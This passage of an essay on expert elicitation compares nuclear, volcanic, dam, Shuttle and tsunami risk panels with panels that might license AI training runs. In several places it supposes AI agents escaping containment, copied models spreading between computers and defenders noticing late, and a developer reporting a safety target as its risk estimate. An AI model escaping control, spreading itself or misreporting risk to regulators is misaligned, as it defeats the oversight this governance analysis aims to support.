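2. Select the experts.
3. Break the problem into precise questions.
4. Give every expert the same balanced background material.
5. Train them in probability and in recognising their own biases.
6. Interview each expert, or each team, in private.
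7. Show them what their answers imply, and let them revise.
8. Combine the answers, keeping every individual answer and showing what effect the dissenting ones have.
9. Document who did what, and why.

None of the nine steps tests the experts on questions with known answers, so the procedure provides no basis for weighting experts by their performance. Training and feedback may improve an expert's answers, but a regulator who follows every step exactly still won't know whether that expert's 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time.

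The experts must meet five criteria. They should have the necessary knowledge, have shown that they can apply it, represent a broad range of independent views and approaches, allow their names to be published with their judgments, and disclose all potential conflicts of interest. The naming requirement is stricter than the earlier practice in NUREG-1150, a large study of severe accidents at five American reactors, where experts could stay anonymous. Disclosure lets opponents raise a conflict of interest at a hearing.

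Kotra and colleagues' firmest position is that elicitation is not an acceptable substitute for experiments or analysis that an applicant could reasonably carry out, and they worry that it could become an excuse for skipping them. An AI company would face the same temptation, because a month of interviews costs far less than delaying a run for new tests. A regulator could guard against this by asking panel members which feasible test would most change their answers and requiring the company to run it before the interviews.

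Following the staff's procedure did not guarantee that NRC would accept an elicitation's conclusions in a licence application, although a flawed procedure would weaken them. If a case went to a hearing, the licensing board could give expert evidence whatever weight it chose. The panel's probability was therefore one piece of evidence, whereas the pooled probability determines the decision under the AI rule discussed here. Errors in choosing or questioning the panel are more serious for an AI licence because no board weighs the panel's answer against other evidence before the decision takes effect.

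### Ten volcanologists at Yucca Mountain

DOE's best-known elicitation for the repository concerned volcanoes. Small volcanoes had erupted near the site in the geological past, and rising magma could break into the tunnels where the waste would lie. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) asked ten experts for the yearly probability that magma would enter the repository over the next 10,000 years. The event and time horizon were defined much more precisely than in most questions about AI catastrophe.

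The panel included scientists from inside and outside the Yucca Mountain project. They attended four workshops and two field trips, practised stating probabilities, gave individual interviews, and saw the consequences of their answers before finalising them. Each expert built a branching model with alternative assumptions about where, when and how often volcanoes form, and gave each branch a probability. Coppersmith and Perman set out to create conditions that justified weighting the experts equally, and judged at the end that they had succeeded.

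The individual experts' mean estimates ranged from 0.16 to 3.3 in 100 million per year. Coppersmith and Perman put the pooled mean at 1.5 in 100 million, with a 90% range from 0.054 to 4.9 in 100 million. Later documents put the 1996 mean slightly higher, at 1.6 in *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, by Coppersmith, Jenni and colleagues, and 1.7 in *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008). The figures probably differ because DOE changed the repository's planned layout, which changed the size of the target that magma could hit.

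Under the repository rules, DOE could leave an event out of its safety assessment if its yearly chance was below 1 in 100 million, equivalent to 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years. The estimated chance was close to this limit, so it mattered how it was summarised. The table shows the ten experts' means combined using several formulas.

| Formula applied to the ten means | Chances in 100 million per year |
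|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.46 |
| Arithmetic mean without the highest and lowest | 1.39 |
| Median | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean | 1.07 |

All four results are above the limit, so none of these formulas would have let DOE leave volcanoes out of the assessment. The highest result is only 36% above the lowest, whereas the arithmetic and geometric means differed tenfold on the invented AI panel. Only four of the ten experts had means below 1 in 100 million, including one at 0.99 in 100 million, so a rule requiring a majority below the limit would also have kept volcanoes in.

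Screening by the median of the pooled distribution instead of the mean could have led to a different decision. Each expert gave a range of possible rates as well as a mean, and a few high rates can pull a mean well above the median. Approximating each expert's distribution as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to the published 5th and 95th percentiles, gives a pooled median of about 0.7 in 100 million. This is below the limit, so DOE could have left volcanoes out. The approximation is rough, and the true median is probably somewhat higher because the pooled distribution has a long tail towards low rates. But the median was close enough to the limit that a regulator would have needed to choose between the mean and the median before seeing the results.

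The mean is easier to defend when the damage is very large, because it gives the probability of the event. If someone thinks eruption rates of 5 and 0.1 in 100 million a year are equally likely, their probability of an eruption next year is the average, 2.55 in 100 million.

Coppersmith and Perman also tested how much the result depended on who was on the panel. They created 1,000 artificial panels by drawing ten members at random from the real panel, allowing repeats, and recalculated the answer for each. They concluded that a repeat of the study would probably not give a significantly different result. But near a legal limit, even a small difference can change the decision. Based on the spread of the ten means, about 7% of such panels would have had an average below 1 in 100 million and screened volcanoes out.

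The same test gives a weaker result on the invented AI panel. If five members are drawn at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, about 21% of the new panels average 2% or less and approve the run. A regulator could run this test on any panel in minutes. But the test assumes the existing members are typical of other qualified experts, so it cannot detect a panel drawn from only one community.

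The volcanologists agreed more closely than AI experts do because they shared evidence and a common form of model. Differences among the volcanologists accounted for only about a third of the total variance in the result, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. The largest part of that uncertainty, about 40%, came from estimating a rate from few past eruptions.

In 1999, an aerial magnetic survey of the region suggested that there might be more buried volcanoes than the panel had allowed for. DOE restarted the elicitation in 2004 and collected more data until 2006, partly by drilling. Most of the buried volcanic rock turned out to be old. The youngest buried volcanoes dated from about 3.9 million years ago and were 20 to 25 kilometres south of the site.

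The new data did not narrow the range. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* reports an updated 90% range of about 0.06 to 10 in 100 million per year, with an upper end roughly twice as high as in 1996. This suggests that the 1996 range was too narrow, because the experts had not considered some of the theories and shapes of eruption that later seemed plausible. The mean rose slightly while the median fell slightly, which made the choice between them more important.

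The two results do not independently confirm each other, because DOE reconvened the expert panel instead of recruiting a completely new one. They also cannot be checked against events. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5 in 100 million per year would take about 200 million years without an eruption through the site. The repository never got a licensing decision. DOE applied in 2008, and the government moved to withdraw the application in 2010.

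### Pipe breaks and the choice of average

In estimates of how often reactor pipes break, the method of pooling the experts' answers affected the results more than anything else the analysts tested. If a large pipe breaks, the reactor can lose its cooling water and the fuel can overheat. American rules required emergency cooling that could handle the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. The NRC considered relaxing the requirements for the largest breaks, which seemed extremely unlikely, so that plants could concentrate on smaller and more common ones. It therefore needed to know how often pipes of each size break.

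Tregoning, Abramson and Scott (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, asked about a dozen specialists to estimate how often these accidents would occur. At a 2004 meeting, the NRC's advisers had already described a draft of the study as the technical basis for choosing a break size. The experts considered operating experience, computer models of cracks, and how pipes age. Reactors have had many small leaks and cracks but no complete break of a main cooling pipe, so the experts had to extrapolate from frequent minor failures to a very rare major one. AI experts would have to extrapolate from minor containment failures in the same way.

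According to *Risk-Informed Changes to the Licensing Basis*, a set of MIT lecture slides, the panel generally agreed about what causes pipes to fail, but individual members were very uncertain about their numerical estimates, which varied widely. An AI panel might similarly agree on the steps that lead to a disaster but differ a thousandfold on its probability.

Tregoning and colleagues used the geometric mean for their main results, which kept the group's estimate near the middle of the panelists' estimates. The arithmetic mean gave significantly higher frequencies. They also tested other choices, including how to correct for overconfidence, and found that the method of combining estimates affected the results most. They therefore declined to recommend a single set of estimates for every regulatory use.

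This effect grows as the experts disagree more. If their estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and typically differ from the median by a factor of three, the arithmetic mean of a large panel is about 1.8 times the geometric mean. If they typically differ by a factor of ten, the arithmetic mean is about 14 times the geometric mean.

A difference this large could change how a plant must be engineered. Suppose a regulator relaxes the rules for breaks less frequent than 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, and the geometric mean reaches that frequency at a diameter of six inches. Suppose also that breaks become ten times rarer each time the diameter doubles. If the arithmetic mean is 14 times higher, it reaches that frequency at about 13 inches. If the regulator used the arithmetic mean, the plant would have to meet the full requirements for breaks more than twice as wide, even though the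 experts' estimates are the same.

The geometric mean may have been reasonable if the pipe specialists' estimates differed mostly because of noise, but it gave too little weight to any specialist who knew of a mechanism the others underrated, such as a form of corrosion. NRC's choice is not a good precedent for training runs, where experts often hold rival theories.

The NRC never adopted the relaxed rule and formally ended the work in 2016, but engineers still use the panel's estimates in risk studies. NRC staff revisited the 2008 estimates in a later report, which doesn't set or change any regulatory position. Small breaks happen often enough that the estimates for them can gradually be checked against experience. Checking the estimates for the largest breaks would take far longer. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year with 95% confidence, a fleet of 100 reactors would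 have to run for about 3,000 years without a large break.

### A panel that regulators could test

In the 1990s, the NRC and the Commission of the European Communities jointly studied the consequences of reactor accidents. Their computer programs predicted how radioactive material would spread through the air, settle on the ground and harm people, but many of the inputs were uncertain. Kotra and colleagues describe an early part of the work, in which 16 international experts gave probability distributions for how material disperses in and settles out of the atmosphere. The experts had to be willing to let reviewers see their names beside their answers if necessary.

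The organisers asked about quantities that were measurable in principle, such as the concentration of a substance at a given distance downwind. This made seed questions possible, because scientists can release a harmless tracer gas, measure it downwind, and compare the results with the experts' percentiles. The analysts could therefore pool the experts' answers using both performance weights and equal weights, and see which pool fitted the measurements better.

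The study's final distributions nevertheless used equal weights. The organisers had balanced the panels between Europeans and Americans, and equal weights gave both sides the same influence. If performance weighting had given most of the influence to two or three experts from one side, the other side might have been less willing to use the results. An international AI agreement could have the same problem if one country's experts did much better on the seed questions.

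The joint study's panels later became part of Cooke and Goossens's collection of 45 studies. Performance weights almost always beat equal weights in that collection, but they were tested on the same seed questions used to set them, so the results do not show that the joint study was wrong to use equal weights. These comparisons are still better evidence about accuracy than the seismic, volcanic and pipe-break studies offer, because they check experts' answers against measurements.

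The measurements tested only the experts' knowledge of how a plume spreads, not their ability to judge whether the reactor would fail. For a training run, a regulator could similarly test experts on how quickly a copied model would spread between computers or how soon defenders would notice it. Good scores would support their estimates of the damage after an escape much more than their estimates of how likely an escape is.

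## Expert probabilities checked against outcomes in volcanoes, dams, spaceflight and tsunami defence

Checking the pipe-break panel's estimates for the largest breaks would take thousands of years. In the five cases below, outcomes came soon enough to check the experts' judgments. The cases differ in how the experts produced their numbers and in how good the test was.

| Case | Method | Test |
|---|---|---|
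| Montserrat volcano | Formal elicitation with the Classical Model | What the volcano did, usually over the next 12 months |
| Embankment near Boston | Individual predictions with stated ranges | The height at which the embankment failed |
| British dams | Formal elicitation with the Classical Model | Seed questions only |
| Space Shuttle | Informal estimates and, separately, calculated risk studies | 135 flights |
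| Fukushima | Questionnaire survey that set weights in a hazard model | The tsunami of March 2011 |

### Repeated forecasts on Montserrat

In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano began to erupt on Montserrat, a small Caribbean island. The British government is responsible for managing the danger. Domes of lava grew and collapsed into pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and rock. *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) reports that the eruption led to the evacuation of about 60% of the island. In June 1997, a flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone.

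Comprehensive risk assessments began that December. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, describe the method, which they helped to run. The scientific committee that took over the work in 2003 usually met every six months:

1. The committee reviewed the observatory's latest data, computer models and the history of similar volcanoes.
2. Each expert gave probabilities for perhaps 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large dome collapse in the next year.
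3. Analysts combined the answers using the Classical Model.
4. A computer simulation combined the results with census data to estimate the yearly chance of death for residents of each zone and for people working there.

A forecast expired early if a significant event changed the volcano's condition. A licence for a training run could likewise state that a containment breach suspends it until the panel has answered again.

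Aspinall and Wadge later checked 110 of the scenario probabilities against what happened, using the Brier skill score, which is positive when a forecast has a smaller penalty than a baseline forecast. They classed 75 of the 110 as critical to life, and 83% of those beat the baseline. No hazard took the scientists by surprise or exceeded the largest size they had allowed for, which is encouraging for anyone worried that panels leave out important scenarios.

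The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because the panel's own members did the scoring and the baseline was an "uninformed" forecast. If that means 50% for every yes-or-no scenario, an expert beats it just by being on the right side of 50%. The share of wins also ignores the size of the misses. If a panel gives ten scenarios a 10% chance each and three of them happen, seven forecasts beat a 50% baseline, but the average squared error is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, the same as the baseline's.

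The test also doesn't show that performance weights helped, because it doesn't compare them with equal weights. Cooke and Goossens make that comparison for an early Montserrat panel of 11 experts with eight seed questions. Performance weights gave one expert all the weight and reached a statistical accuracy of 0.66, against 0.53 for equal weights. Both scores were calculated on the same questions used to set the performance weights.

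It is harder to tell which decisions the probabilities changed. Cooke and colleagues call the Classical Model a key decision-support procedure during the eruption. Aspinall and Wadge more cautiously report that officials redrew zone boundaries many times, but that few if any of those decisions can be traced directly to specific advice from the committee, though most were consistent with it. The observatory gave the day-to-day warnings, and officials never told the committee how they had reached their decisions. Montserrat had a panel and a pooled probability, but no agreed limit on tolerable risk to serve as the threshold t.

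The volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and the 2014 assessment. Aspinall and Wadge credit measures informed by the risk assessments. They say several flows went far enough towards populated areas that they could easily have killed people if officials had not updated the access restrictions. This is plausible, but most of the population had left, and the observatory's daily monitoring would have saved lives even without the elicitation.

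### Seven predictions of one collapse

In the 1970s Hynes and Vanmarcke ran a much harsher test. Engineers had built a trial embankment on soft clay for a highway across tidal marshes north of Boston. Invited specialists received results from test drillings, geological data and measurements from the early stages of filling. They then predicted how much more fill the embankment could take before it failed, and gave ranges.

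*The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) lists seven forecasts of how much higher an embankment could be built before it failed. The embankment failed after another 18.7 feet. None of the seven 50% ranges contained that figure, and four of the seven wider ranges, which the paper describes as 95% intervals, missed it too.

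If the experts' errors were independent and their ranges correct, all seven 50% ranges would miss about once in 128 trials, and four or more of the 95% ranges would miss about once in 5,000. But all seven experts were predicting the same collapse. If they shared a mistaken idea about how the clay would deform, their misses are closer to one independent error than to seven. The test is therefore weak evidence about how often engineers are overconfident, though it illustrates well how a whole panel can be wrong together.

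Other specialists did badly on larger sets of questions. Winkler and colleagues report that ten space-systems experts each answered eight questions about reliability, and 35 of their 80 ranges missed the true value when about eight should have. Physicists measuring constants such as the speed of light have also tended to publish error bars that later measurements showed to be too small.

### Eleven experts on leaking dams

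Internal erosion happens when water seeping through an earth dam carries soil away, and it can destroy the dam. The British government wanted a cheap way to detect it early. How often an owner has to inspect a dam depends on how fast the damage progresses, since a monthly inspection is little use against a process that takes a day.

Brown and Aspinall (2004), in *Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process*, describe two workshops on the subject. At the second, eleven specialists answered 11 seed questions and 63 target questions in one session. The organisers let the Classical Model give low scorers zero weight, provided a majority of the panel kept some weight, and it excluded five of the eleven.

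Members of the first workshop had also rated one another. Some respected experts did much worse on the seed questions than their colleagues' ratings suggested, and some quieter ones did better. Brown and Aspinall consider this common among specialists. A regulator who picks AI panellists by reputation should expect the same mismatch.

Most of the experts gave ranges that Brown and Aspinall judged too narrow, especially for quantities that might vary by orders of magnitude. On one question about how quickly a dam would fail, no single value fell within more than four of the eleven experts' ranges. Pooling the experts' answers corrected much of this problem. In Cooke and Goossens's figures, statistical accuracy was only 0.011 for the expert with the highest combined score, but 0.49 for the equally weighted pool and 0.62 for the performance-weighted pool. The individual ranges were narrow but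 covered different values, so averaging them produced a wide range.

No dam failures have tested the target answers. The organisers compared them with a questionnaire sent to 117 dam owners and engineers, and the two differed widely on the speed of failure. The panel's best estimates were that only 2% of dams with a clay core would survive erosion for more than about four months, while the questionnaire put the figure at 75%. Brown and Aspinall nevertheless call the elicitation "broadly consistent" with the questionnaire, which is hard to accept for the speed of failure, the question that matters most to inspections.

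The questionnaire answers are also estimates. People who had dealt with real incidents were asked how long the dam would have lasted if nobody had intervened. Such incidents probably overrepresent slow erosion, because it gives owners more time to notice and respond. The panel may have been right, but this comparison can't confirm it.

### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle estimates were mostly informal. The physicist Richard Feynman compared them in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident. Working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

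Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so at a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster, the chance of at least one failure in 25 flights is about 40%. Challenger broke up on the 25th Shuttle flight after a seal in one booster failed.

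Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center said 1 in 300, management said 1 in 100,000 and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Taking 1.5 in 100 for the consultant, the arithmetic mean of the four is about 1 in 220 and the geometric mean about 1 in 2,100, a tenfold gap like the one on the invented AI panel. Neither Shuttle loss came from the main engines, so the flights can't show which average was more accurate.

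One federal review panel had a role close to that of a licensing panel. It estimated the nuclear risk before launches carrying plutonium, and the White House used its figures to decide whether to proceed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, the panel put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, based on 1,903 earlier launches. NASA officials distrusted the calculation and kept to 1 in 100,000. Their chief engineer described that figure as a "design objective", and the dispute was still unresolved when Challenger exploded.

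NASA treated its goal as an estimate. An AI developer could do the same by designing its safeguards to keep risk below 2% and then reporting that target as its estimate of the risk.

Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the data in an earlier study gave a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, but NASA "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the sponsor had apparently ordered the change and that nothing quantitative supported it. A regulator should therefore require a panel to publish the data it received and any figure it was told to use.

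NASA had a reason to distrust such calculations. A study for the Apollo programme had given less than a 5% chance of success, and Apollo then landed astronauts on the Moon without losing anyone in space. Jones argues that fear of the risk drove the extraordinary effort that prevented deaths. If so, a pessimistic forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it, and managers may then learn to ignore the next one.

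The Shuttle flew 135 missions and two ended in loss, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 on every flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of two or more losses was 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was about one in a million. Exactly two losses were about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

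Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's last full risk model to recalculate the risk at different points in the programme. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. An earlier version of the figures, reported in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the flights leading up to Challenger. At that rate, NASA had only an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss, so either NASA was lucky or the model, whose builders knew about both accidents, exaggerates the early risk.

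Nobody could have known the exact risk, but one of the predictive studies that Benjamin and colleagues list had put it at 1 in 35, and the booster record was available to anyone who asked. The programme's manager nonetheless told Florida Today that nobody could have known the real risk at the time.

Repeated flights alone did not make the Shuttle much safer. Hamlin found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had fixed the main sources of risk. Large gains came only after the accidents. In the meantime, officials treated each safe return as evidence that known damage was acceptable. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a booster seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. A developer that has contained several escaped AI agents could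 make the same mistake by treating those incidents as evidence that its containment works.

Benjamin and colleagues also tried to measure how much risk a careful calculation would have missed. They estimate that just before the Challenger flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed study of the known dangers would have given. They found a similar gap in nuclear power. An American study from the 1970s had predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, but the world had three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. Counting the three Fukushima meltdowns separately raises that to almost seven times.

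If the same factor of five applied to an AI risk model, a regulator with a 2% limit could approve a run only when the modelled risk was below 0.4%. There is no good reason to expect exactly that factor for AI, and the correction applies only to a model built from listed steps. Experts who answer the direct question may already have allowed for unlisted dangers, so multiplying their answers by five could count those dangers twice.

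### The tsunami survey before Fukushima

Japan's coastal nuclear plants have to withstand waves that may arrive less than once in a thousand years. *Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis*, by Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama, models how often waves of each height would reach the coast. A logic tree branches wherever scientists disagree, for example over how large an earthquake a stretch of seabed can produce. Each path through the tree gives its own hazard curve, weighted by the product of its branches' weights. Where the branches represented competing hypotheses, Annaka and colleagues took the weights from a survey of tsunami and earthquake specialists.

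This was a survey rather than a formal elicitation like the one at Yucca Mountain, where each volcanologist built a separate model. Respondents to such a questionnaire can weigh only the hypotheses printed on it, so their weights cannot account for an earthquake that the form leaves out.

The work had close ties to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated Fukushima Daiichi. An earlier version, *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach* (Annaka, Satake and colleagues), had authors from TEPCO and its engineering subsidiary, and included a trial calculation for the Pacific coast of north-east Japan. One of its TEPCO authors, Ken Yanagisawa, also co-wrote *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (Takeda, Annaka and colleagues, 2006), which warned that a tsunami might exceed the height a plant was designed for. In March 2011 a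 tsunami exceeded that height at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down.

So a TEPCO employee had helped to publish a warning of the possibility five years earlier, though not a probability for the site. Publishing a hazard model doesn't show how the company's managers used it. The case therefore shouldn't be treated as a repeat of NASA's, where officials are on record replacing a number they disliked.

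One disaster also can't show whether the specialists' weights were reasonable. Suppose they had given 75% of the weight to a theory that waves overtop a plant's defences once in 10,000 years, and 25% to a theory that this happens once in 500 years. After such a wave, the second theory's weight should rise from 25% to 87%. The wave is strong evidence for the second theory, but a weight of 25% could still have been reasonable beforehand.

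Annaka and colleagues presented mean curves as well as medians and other percentiles. For a plant close to a limit, the choice between mean and median could have changed the decision, as at Yucca Mountain.

### Repetition, feedback and unwelcome numbers

Overconfidence is the most consistent problem in these cases. The embankment and dam experts gave ranges that were too narrow, and the Shuttle and reactor studies left out important dangers. Montserrat's scientists avoided large surprises, and unlike the others, they had the advantage of repeatedly forecasting the same volcano and seeing the results within a year.

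Weather forecasters have this advantage to a much greater degree. Winkler and colleagues cite a study of 17,514 rain forecasts in Chicago whose stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies almost perfectly. They point to repetition, good data, feedback and rewards for accuracy as reasons. Training also helps beginners. In one experiment, students gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time. The ranges missed it 39% of the time at first and 12% after extensive feedback.

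However, the skill does not always carry over to other questions, even about the weather. In another study, weather forecasters gave probabilities for fixed bands of temperature and rainfall. Their 50% ranges contained the true value only 27% of the time, and 30% of outcomes fell in the extreme 2% of their distributions. They were about as badly calibrated as non-experts answering general-knowledge questions.

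A standing AI panel could forecast test results and minor incidents repeatedly and have its answers scored quickly. If it answered 20 such questions a quarter, it would have 80 scored forecasts after a year and would pass Montserrat's 110 in its second year. It would have no such practice or quick scoring for catastrophe, and the weather study suggests that good scores on related questions are only modest evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe. The panel's data would also be poor, because each frontier model differs from the last, whereas the Montserrat experts kept forecasting the same volcano.

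NASA's managers could set aside the 1 in 40 estimate because nothing obliged them to use it. A decision rule fixed in advance would require the official who compares P with t to act on the panel's estimate. The company could still influence that estimate, because it would choose much of the evidence that the panel sees.

These cases are also a selected sample. Investigators studied the Shuttle and Fukushima because disasters had happened, while Willy Aspinall, who helped to run the Montserrat and dam elicitations, is an author of the main accounts of both. Suppose 1,000 projects each carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster and their experts all estimate it correctly. There is a 63% chance that at least one project ends in disaster, and investigators would then find an estimate that looks absurdly low. They would not examine the equally correct estimates for the projects that had no disaster.
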